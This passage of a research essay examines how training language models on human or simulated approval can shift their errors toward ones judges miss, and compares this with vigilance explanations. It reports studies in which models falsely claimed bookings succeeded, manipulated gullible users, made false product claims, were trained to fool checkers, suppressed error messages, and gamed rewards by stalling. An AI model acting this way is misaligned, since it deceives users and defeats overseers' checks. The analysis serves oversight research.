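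However, noise in the ratings can turn into a systematic preference in the reward model. Wu trained reward models on labels with half of the preferences reversed, so that the labels carried no information. The models' scores tended to rise with the length of the answer, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. Reversing half of the preferences is an extreme level of corruption, and a computer did it, not people. But the result suggests that when human judgements carry little information, a reward model may score answers on superficial features such as length.

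Wu also found that the damage depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the most closely matched answers did nearly as much damage as reversing half of all labels at random. Reversing them on the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference did much less. Raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so the overall share of bad labels may understate the harm.

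### What training does with the ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a model learns when its users reward the wrong things. The researchers took a small Llama 3 model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by AI models.

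In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Lang and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent suppresses its error messages, but here a language model learned the behaviour in conversation.

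In another setting, users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Users whom the researchers described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

These errors clearly depended on the operator, since a single model made different errors for different users. They are also hard to detect from averages, because 98% of conversations seem normal. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

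Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so their results show what training does if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do. They argue that a small minority would be enough. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model's earlier safety training discouraged most of it and the method relied on random variation in the model's answers to find higher-scoring ones.

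#### Satisfaction and false claims rising together

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured models' false claims before and after training. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning statements made without regard to whether they are true. The models came from the same group's earlier project, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a large AI model played customers and chose the better of two conversations with a shopping assistant. No people rated the training conversations.

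The assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer needs a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a list of features, which sometimes omits the one the customer needs. The table shows how often a Llama 3 assistant claimed that the cheapest product had that feature.

| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
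|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant became more likely in every case to say that a product had the feature, but the increase was far larger when that claim was unsupported or false. The share of its answers that received the simulated customer's top rating rose to more than 80%. When the researchers asked the model directly whether a product had the feature, its estimates had changed less than its claims to customers. Training seems to have weakened the connection between the model's estimates and its claims, without making it much more confused about the products.

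Liang and colleagues also report increases in four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The increases were large in the shopping task and smaller, mostly 4 to 10%, on two other sets of questions. These measurements are less reliable than those in the table because they depend on an AI judge to identify misleading language. The team had 1,200 people label a sample. The judge's labels matched the majority's in 70 to 90% of cases, but the people agreed with each other only slightly.

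#### Training on real human judgements

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 involved a real product and customers' clicks, and it shows that the problem can get past a large developer's checks and reach the public. It is weaker evidence about causes because OpenAI had changed several things at once. OpenAI's account also doesn't include a measurement of how often users accepted wrong answers.

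Sharma and colleagues found that using the Claude 2 reward model could increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the kind of sycophancy and the method. Some forms increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. For example, the model gave more biased feedback on arguments that the user claimed to like. But when the team kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, those answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

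In a further test with the 266 misconceptions, the team told a model to agree with the user, generated 4,096 answers and kept the best. When the Claude 2 reward model made the selection, about 75% of the chosen answers on the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. Selection by the reward model made the answers better overall, as in the first worked example of selection by approval, but it left many errors that a better judge would have removed.

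Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test, though with an AI judge. They trained copies of a small Llama model with the same method and prompts, and changed only the judge's instructions. Some instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, while others emphasised its opposite. An AI model had written the instructions without being asked to encourage sycophancy, but several of them encouraged it. One rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

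For all 20 values, the copy trained to emphasise the value ended up agreeing inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The average gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps of training, 1.1 after 250 and about 3 after 1,000. This fits the prediction that more optimization pressure strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. But the effect was small, even though the team had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the copy trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately more often for some values and less often for others.

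### Where sycophancy comes from

If a model already agreed with users before anyone rated its outputs, selection by approval cannot have created this tendency, though it may have strengthened it. Researchers have disagreed for years about when sycophancy appears, and Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before any preference training, and that preference training neither increased nor removed this agreement. A later repeat of one of their tests on OpenAI's models found little or no sycophancy until after further training. In 2026, different teams have traced the behaviour to the early stages of learning to predict text, to later training in general, and to preference training in particular.

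Yao and colleagues argue that part of the confusion comes from how people measure it. Researchers usually count how often a model changes its answer after the user suggests another. That depends on how strongly the suggestion influences the model, but also on how firmly the model held its answer in the first place. To separate the two, they read off the probability that the model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question, and define

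gap = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The suggested answer can overtake the model's own only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a gap of log 8, or about 2.1. If a suggestion changes these probabilities to 60% and 30%, the gap falls to about 0.7, so the push is 1.4 and the model keeps its answer. A model that started at 50% and 25%, a gap of 0.7, would switch after the same push.

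The team applied this to 13 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from five families. Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and at least one version with further training, called post-training. Some families also had checkpoints from between the stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization is a form of preference training that works directly from recorded comparisons. The study used no human judges because the questions had known answers.

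Sycophancy turned out to include two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. Ten comparisons of this kind, each run on five pairs of base and released models with four sets of questions, gave 200 cases. The direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of them. Post-training made models much firmer, increasing the typical lead of their own answer by a factor of two to twenty. They therefore changed their answers less often, even though suggestions pushed them at least as much.

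The results were different when the researchers challenged a model's correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model abandoned its answer more often than its base model did, even when the researchers compared answers in which both had been equally confident. The released models abandoned the answers they were least confident in more than half the time. Naming a wrong alternative in the reply had an even stronger effect, and post-trained models switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases.

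The models already tended to give way after supervised fine-tuning, before the stage that used comparisons, which complicates the support this result seems to offer the selection argument. In Tülu-3, the fine-tuned model gave way most and preference training reduced the behaviour, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. So the behaviour can appear without preference training, which can then increase or reduce it. Approval may still have had an indirect influence if the example answers used in fine-tuning came from chatbots that earlier raters had shaped, but we can't tell from this study whether they did.

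The finding about base models is less of a problem. Selection can only favour errors that a model already makes at least occasionally, so a base model that defers to claims in its prompt gives selection something to work on. It does mean that we can't take a chatbot's deference as proof that human approval produced it. (The study has limits of its own: the main experiments covered only models with seven or eight billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and did not reason first.)

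Sycophancy also depends on what a model is told about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user just before the user's message, with no further training. Inappropriate agreement rose in all of them, by an average of seven percentage points. Without the paragraph, the rates ranged from 0.18% to nearly 48%. Developers commonly use some kind of preference training for such chatbots, so the low end of this range suggests that a model trained this way can still show very little sycophancy, at least on test questions of this type.

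### Do people then accept more errors?

All the evidence so far concerns ratings or models. To show that training makes people accept more errors, researchers have to give the trained model's outputs to people. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school-level maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a larger model to write solutions and a smaller one to check them. They sometimes trained the larger model to be "helpful", rewarding it most for correct solutions that the checker rated as correct, and otherwise to be "sneaky", rewarding it most for wrong solutions that the checker rated as correct. They trained the two models in turn, so the checker improved as well.

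People then judged the solutions under time pressure. As the model's training went on, their accuracy fell on the sneaky solutions, whose flaws had become subtler, and rose on the helpful ones. An AI checker provided the reward during training, so this result supports the assumption that errors that get past an automatic judge tend to get past people too. The selection argument needs this assumption whenever a reward model replaces people.

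However, the sneaky model is a poor stand-in for an ordinary chatbot. Its reward was always higher for a wrong solution than for a correct one, so training did not push it to get better at maths. In preference training, correct answers usually score well, and many errors disappear. The experiment shows how misleading a model can become when training rewards only convincing errors, but it does not measure how far preference training moves a model in that direction.

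Kirchner and colleagues also report that when they rewarded the model only for reaching the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to evaluate. Approval is therefore not the only kind of reward that can make outputs hard to check. This differs somewhat from Wen and colleagues' control, in which training on true correctness raised false approvals much less than training on imitated human judgement did. The two measurements are not quite the same, because people who judge solutions less accurately may be rejecting good ones as well as accepting bad ones.

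#### Shoppers who found out later

In an experiment in the *RLHS* paper by Liang and colleagues, 200 people each used one of two shopping assistants trained on ratings from simulated customers. One assistant's simulated customers gave their ratings straight after the conversation, while the other's first learned more about how the purchase had turned out. The human participants rated their assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then found out whether the product met their requirement, and could return it. Everyone then rated the assistant again.

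| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The researchers scored a decision as −1 if the product failed to meet the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on the price, if the product was suitable. On this scale, people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings did slightly worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Yet they were just as satisfied at first as the other group.

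This is strong evidence that real people can approve of bad advice from a model trained on approval, even when the people who approved during training were simulated. But nobody in the study used the original, untrained assistant, so we can't tell whether people were easier to mislead than before. Customers saw only prices, so they had little chance of catching a false claim about a feature from either assistant. The harm probably came from more false claims rather than a greater chance that people would believe each one, and the false approval rate measures only that chance.

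#### Larger models and persuasive models

Two large studies with human participants support the same conclusion, though they test slightly different questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Early models often avoided difficult questions. Larger models with more training, including training on human feedback, gave plausible but wrong answers much more often, and human supervisors frequently overlooked some of these errors.

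This is roughly what we would expect if raters penalise refusals more than factual errors, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did. But the later models differed from the earlier ones in both size and training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the change came from human feedback. A model that stops refusing will also give more wrong answers, even if each is as easy to spot as before.

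In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues measured how far nearly 77,000 people in Britain changed their opinions after discussing political issues with AI models. Training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The target was real people's responses, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. But participants reported their opinions on issues and did not judge whether particular claims were true. Someone may be persuaded by the true parts of an argument while doubting the rest. Also, few developers train a general chatbot for persuasion alone.

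### The weakest step

The last of the three steps, that people accept more errors after preference training, has the weakest support. Real raters clearly reward things besides correctness, although how much they favour agreement varies widely between datasets. Models also learn what a reward favours, though the most dramatic examples come from simulated raters, and preference training sometimes reduces sycophancy. But most of the human experiments on accepted errors lack either an ordinary training reward or a comparison with the same model before training. Wen and colleagues came closest to having both, though how ordinary their training was is disputed. We have good reason to expect a higher false approval rate after preference training, but we will have little direct evidence of how large the increase usually is until someone repeats their comparison with a sounder reward.

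## What selection by approval adds to explanations based on vigilance

If people accept more wrong answers from a model after training than before, they may have become worse at judging, or the wrong answers may have become harder to judge. Both can happen at once, and we can't tell which happened from the false approval rate alone. Since the 1950s, demographers have had a method for separating two such causes, and we can use it here if we know what kinds of errors the model makes and how often people miss each kind.

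### Splitting the false approval rate

Sort a model's errors into types. Let s be a type's share of all errors and m its miss rate, the chance that the judge approves an error of that type. Then

false approval rate = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + s₃m₃ + …

In the worked example of selection by approval, three quarters of the errors were visible, and raters missed 10% of them. The rest were hidden, and raters missed 80% of those. The false approval rate was therefore 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 27.5%. After one round of selection, hidden errors made up about 73% of all errors, which raised the false approval rate to about 61% with the same miss rates.

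The vigilance-based account is about the miss rates: a tired, distracted or overly trusting judge misses more errors of a given type. Selection changes the shares. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a method for dividing a difference between two rates along these lines in 1955. Demographers use it to find out, for example, how much of the gap between two death rates arises because one population is older. In the version that Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out, each change is multiplied by the average of the other quantity, and the results are added up over all types:

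change in rate = sum of (average share × change in miss rate) + sum of (average miss rate × change in share)

Now suppose that the judge's attention slips, so that they miss 30% of visible errors and 85% of hidden ones.

| | Attentive judge | Inattentive judge | Gain from restoring attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 27.5% | 43.8% | 16 points |
| After one round of selection | 60.9% | 70.0% | 9 points |

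If selection and inattention both occur, the rate rises by 42.5 points, from 27.5% to 70%. By Kitagawa's method, about 13 of those points come from inattention and 30 from selection. Restoring attention lowers the rate less after selection because inattention in this example mostly affects visible errors, and selection has removed most of those. That assumption is reasonable for errors that the judge lacks the information to see, since looking harder won't reveal them, but it is less safe for errors that a careful person could find with some effort.

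A change in the mix of error types matters only if people miss some types more often than others, and they often do. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. If the judge's errors shrank from four points to two, the same experts would miss 71% of them instead of 45%, although smaller errors would presumably do less harm.

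Miss rates can also rise without any loss of attention, because training can teach a model to present the same mistake, such as a wrong drug dose, more persuasively. We can describe this as a higher miss rate for wrong doses or, if we count wrong doses in polished prose as a separate type of error, as a change in the shares of each type. Both descriptions are correct, so we can't identify the cause from the arithmetic alone. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues compared the same wrong answers before and after training, so someone who sorted errors by answer and attributed every change in miss rates to vigilance would blame the evaluators for the whole increase.

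To find the cause, researchers would have to give outputs from before and after training to both rested and tired evaluators, which would fill in all four cells of the table above. Wen and colleagues varied only the outputs, but they also checked effort and found that evaluators worked about as hard on the outputs from after training as on those from before. That check is the closest existing test, and it is evidence against lost effort as the main cause.

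### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations predict different results when something about the judge or the errors changes. The table shows what should happen to a trained model's false approval rate if each explanation alone were true.

| Change | If the judge's state explains the misses | If selection explains the misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Falls back to its level at the start of the session | Hardly changes, because it was high from the start |
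| Bonus for accuracy | Falls if people had stopped trying | Falls little, unless people also reject more correct outputs |
| More time per output | Falls if people were rushing | Falls only for errors that time can reveal |
| Second reader of the same kind | Falls sharply if lapses are independent | Falls less, because both readers miss the same errors |
| Rarer errors of the same types | Rises | Doesn't change |
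| Better-informed judge | Falls by about as much as before training | Falls by much more than before training |

Rest and feedback can reduce the decline in people's detection of targets over a session, but they would not help much with an error that people miss in the first minute of their first session. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments on this decline, starting with Mackworth's. He found that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling people how they were doing could reduce or remove it, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a recent experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people's ability to tell targets from other items declined less than half as much over 18 minutes if they received regular feedback.

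Bonuses are harder to interpret. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, some researchers think much of the decline comes from low motivation and a stricter criterion for reporting a target, with little loss of perception. If so, paying people might restore detection. But a person who earns a bonus for catching errors can either look more closely or just reject more outputs. Rejecting more outputs lowers the false approval rate even for errors the person cannot see, but it also means rejecting more correct answers, so a fair test has to count false rejections too.

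Giving judges more time doesn't distinguish the explanations well, because a drop in false approvals could mean either that the judges had been rushing or that the errors took a long time to find. If judges falsely approve as often with an hour as with ten minutes, both explanations become unlikely, and it becomes more likely that the judges lack the information or skill to find the errors.

#### A second reader

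A second judge helps most when the two judges' mistakes are independent. In the worked example, a single attentive judge misses 61% of errors after one round of selection. If those misses were random lapses, equally likely for any error, two judges would both miss only 37%. If each judge still missed 10% of visible errors and 80% of hidden ones, independently within each type, both would miss 47%. If both judges always missed the same hidden errors, because neither had the information to catch them, the figure would be 58%.

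Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, found that two people's misses were nearly independent in a task made to resemble reading mammograms. Participants searched images for a letter E that appeared in only a tenth of them. People working alone found about 40% of the targets, and pairs who couldn't see each other's results found 71% between them. If two people working alone missed targets independently, they would together find about 64%. The pairs did better because each member found slightly more targets than people working alone did. Given the members' individual scores, independence predicts about 73%. Several participants found each target, so none was hidden from everyone. When the second person could see marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner, they spent less time searching, a kind of reliance that vigilance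 research would lead us to expect.

Studies suggest that AI reviewers can share a blind spot for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on AI-written clinical notes and found that taking more votes did not restore usable detection of omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, so combining reviewers with different weaknesses helped a great deal, but the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. Neither study involved selection, but a model trained to satisfy such reviewers could leave things out without being penalized.

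#### Rarer errors and better information

Training usually makes errors rarer and also changes which kinds remain, so both explanations can apply to the same model. One round of selection in the worked example cut errors from 40% of outputs to 17%, and people tend to miss a larger share of things they seldom see. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment consistent with this, in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Researchers can control for rarity by giving judges equal numbers of wrong outputs from before and after training. If the judges still miss more of the errors from after training, rarity can't be the reason.

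Checking less when errors are rare may also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking nine figures in a financial brief takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through loses ten hours. If a check always finds the error, checking every figure saves time only when the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. If the checker catches only some errors, the threshold is 4.5% divided by the share they catch. With the attentive judge's catch rates from the worked example, the threshold is 6.2% before selection and 11.5% after it. Selection for hidden errors could therefore give people a good reason to check less, and an observer might mistake that for complacency. We don't know how people would respond, because the test in *Counting the Bandages* used an AI reviewer. It checked more as the stated error rate rose but didn't follow the theory closely.

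A better-informed judge, such as a programmer with a complete set of tests, should do better under either explanation, but the explanations differ in how that advantage changes with training. If an informed judge misses 10% of both visible and hidden errors, the ordinary judge's false approval rate is 17.5 points higher than the informed judge's before selection and 51 points higher after it. The gap would not grow if the ordinary judge were merely tired, equally so before and after selection, and the mix of errors stayed the same.

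### Programmers and planted defects

A recent experiment shows how much both the type of error and the way people check can matter. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

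One task was to total the charges on gym members' accounts. The silent defect was ignoring refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, or 79%, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. The researchers traced how far each attempt got, which lets us sort the failures:

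| Where the attempt stopped | Failed tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Few of these people had skipped checking entirely. More than half had made a general check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. One participant explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." An observer can't tell whether a general check like this reflects low effort or not knowing what to look for.

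Between rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done. About 92% checked beyond the supplied tests in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first. The researchers had chosen the defects and balanced them across rounds, so a change in the agent's mix of errors cannot explain the improvement. People had become better at checking, or more suspicious, and this alone reduced failures from 72% to 49%. That result doesn't fit a strong version of the selection argument, in which the judge's state hardly matters.

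The type of defect made an even larger difference. Nine of twelve participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of twelve fixed a defect that merged back-to-back gym classes into one. Participants spent longer on the class task, averaging 8.7 minutes compared with 6.1, and were about as confident. If the agent's mistakes had shifted from the first kind to the second, the same people's failure rate would have risen from 25% to 92% even though they spent more time. These percentages are rough because only twelve people worked on each defect, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

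Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and failed ones 5.8, which suggests that more effort on a task helped, but the successful attempts also include time spent fixing the defect after finding it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct program came in between. This resembles the complacency people develop after a machine has performed well for a while. The researchers call the result suggestive. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before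 one.

The experiment shows that each term in the sum can change the false approval rate substantially. It provides no evidence about which defects training would favour, because the researchers planted the defects.

### When tired approvals become training data

Declining vigilance and selection by approval could also reinforce each other. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents wears people down, and that developers may then train on their approvals. After repeated requests for permission, a user stops reading closely and approves plans that an alert user might question, as long as the explanation is fluent. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users then check the agent's work even less closely, and the cycle repeats.

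Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. They support parts of it with research on fatigue, overreliance and sycophancy, but did not measure the whole loop. They propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue.

The worked example suggests that tiredness alone isn't enough to drive such a loop. Suppose inattentive raters approve 30% of visible errors and 85% of hidden ones during training. After one round, the model is correct 75.5% of the time, compared with 83.1% under attentive raters, but hidden errors make up only 49% of its mistakes instead of 73%. An attentive judge would have a false approval rate of 44% on this model and 61% on the one trained by attentive raters. Raters who approve nearly everything weaken all selection, including selection for hidden errors.

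The loop therefore depends on tiredness changing what raters prefer, which Mitchell and colleagues assume. Suppose an alert rater approves 10% of faulty plans however the agent presents them, while a tired rater approves 20% of those with full details and 60% of those with a smooth summary. Among faulty plans, each round of selection by tired raters then triples the ratio of those with smooth summaries to those with full details. If smooth summaries also make the next user less careful, the loop is complete. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive texts, which makes the preference plausible, but they did not compare tired people with alert ones.

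At least one company already feeds users' reactions back into training, as the loop would require. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, turns users' reactions to its coding agent into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the users' code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. These are reasonable signs of improvement, but an edit can also stay because nobody noticed that it was wrong.

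The same post reports that the agent found ways to exploit its reward, such as asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed because the rate of editing fell, and they changed the reward. They argue that users with real work to do are harder to fool than a simulated test. That is probably true for faults that get in the way of the work, but users may not complain about a hidden defect until long after the agent has received its reward.

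### Has human factors already covered this?

A human factors researcher could fairly object that none of this is new. The field has long studied faults that are hard to notice, and splitting a rate by type of fault doesn't require a theory of AI. Security research also covers opponents who adapt, such as airport smugglers. Airports project fake threats into X-ray images because real ones are rare.

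The objection is right about hidden errors in general. The selection argument adds a reason to expect the mix of errors to shift towards those the judge misses, even though nobody is trying to hide them. Smugglers are the closest precedent, but they deceive on purpose and learn from relatively few attempts. An AI developer wants to remove the errors, and a model in training can receive scores on an enormous number of outputs.

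In a typical vigilance experiment, by contrast, the researcher holds the targets fixed and observes how the person changes. Klein and Feltmate discuss three changes in the observer that could explain declining detection: people demand more evidence before reporting a target, become less able to tell targets from other items, or stop attending for a while.

The usual analysis could therefore mislead researchers who apply it to a trained model. Signal detection theory measures how well a person separates targets from non-targets with a number called d′, which is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. If we treat wrong outputs as targets, the attentive judge in the worked example has a d′ of about 1.9 before selection and 1.0 afterwards, under the theory's standard assumptions. The judge's calculated criterion for reporting errors also becomes stricter. A researcher would normally conclude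 that the judge had become less able to detect errors and more reluctant to object, although the judge treats each type of error exactly as before.

### Different people rate and supervise

The people who shape a model are usually not the people who later supervise it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe an exception in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They reward a code-completion model when users accept its suggestions, which they say is unusual because most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers. If a contractor's blind spots shaped the model, it isn't obvious why the model would fool a doctor or an engineer.

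What matters is how far their blind spots overlap. With two types of error, the effect of selection on a later user is

rise in false approval rate = rise in hidden errors' share × (user's miss rate for hidden errors − user's miss rate for visible errors)

"Hidden" and "visible" still mean hidden from and visible to the raters. One round of selection raised the share of errors that were hidden by about 48 points. This raises the false approval rate by 33 points for a user with the same blind spots as the raters, who misses 80% of hidden errors and 10% of visible ones. The rate rises by less than five points for an expert who misses 15% and 5%, and doesn't rise for a user who misses both types equally often.

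Blind spots sometimes carry over from the evaluators who supply the rewards to other evaluators. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had not supplied the rewards, yet they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. An AI judge's blind spots may carry over less to people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose. But if training on an AI judge's scores turned a model's mistakes into omissions, physicians like these would miss about the same share of its mistakes as before.

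These users would also still miss most of the errors. The formula describes only how selection changes a user's false approval rate, which can be high even if selection doesn't change it. Someone with no medical training might miss 80% of each type of medical error a model makes. Training the model on doctors' ratings would leave that rate at 80%, but it would still help the person if it made the errors less common.

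## Which remedies follow from each explanation

Breaks and better working conditions can make people less likely to miss a given type of error. To change the mix of errors, developers have to change what training rewards.

### Helping the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to help people who supervise AI agents. The simplest address workload, such as enforcing breaks, splitting a long job among several people, and rotating staff between tasks or between working with and without AI. These measures help with errors that a rested person would catch, and regular work without AI also maintains the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade. But breaks and handovers don't help when nobody on the team has the information needed to see the error.

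Deliberate friction slows people down when they make a decision. A supervisor might have to write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, say what evidence would change their mind, or verify something before the agent takes a consequential step. Supervisors who write down an answer first can compare it with the agent's, which could expose some errors that they would otherwise miss because of its confident tone. This does little if they could not have worked out an answer themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a developer who trained on users' ratings might end up removing the friction.

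Some of the measures on the list can reveal hidden errors by giving supervisors more information. An auditor can compare an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions. In Lang and colleagues' example, that record would show the command that suppressed the error messages. Employers can also assign supervision to people with the right expertise and make sure they don't benefit from approving the work.

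### Planted errors

Employers can also plant errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. This is a reasonable check on attention, because if a supervisor who usually catches a certain kind of planted error starts to miss it, their state has probably changed. But the check doesn't measure how many of the model's own errors they catch, unless the planted errors resemble those. The attentive judge from the worked example would get very different scores depending on which errors were planted.

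| Errors in the test | Share the judge catches |
|---|---|
| Planted errors, all visible | 90% |
| The model's errors before selection | 72.5% |
| The model's errors after one round of selection | 39% |

After one round, the model makes about 17 errors per 100 outputs. A manager who trusted the 90% figure would expect fewer than two to get through, but about ten would.

Planted errors can easily be too visible because somebody has to find or invent them. McAleese and colleagues tested their AI critics on two sets of bugs. The first contained bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's code, and these were typically easier for people to spot. For the second, contractors inserted subtle bugs and checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. These were harder to catch and more severe on average, but quite different from the errors that models make, so a test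 using them could make a supervisor look worse than they are. A better test would use the trained model's own errors, found by a more thorough method than the supervisor's.

Supervisors may also learn to look for the planted errors and neglect other errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring supervisors is subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

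### More information and time for raters

Developers can give raters the same kinds of help, which also helps by changing what training rewards, because raters stop rewarding errors they can see. In the rerun of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, for example, accuracy rose when both the model and the reward model had the full text of the story.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which information helps people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models are accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Leaving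 those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then gave raters the fact-checker's help on sentences it was unsure about. Search results and quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did not hurt when it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. When raters also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. As raters improved with practice, even the search results stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues measured the ratings' quality but did not train a model on them, so we don't know how much the better ratings would have reduced hidden errors.

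Giving reviewers more time also has limits, because it would not fill gaps in their knowledge. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues took about 50 minutes per example and could run the code and look things up, but they still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular programming libraries well and some bugs were difficult.

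### AI-written critiques

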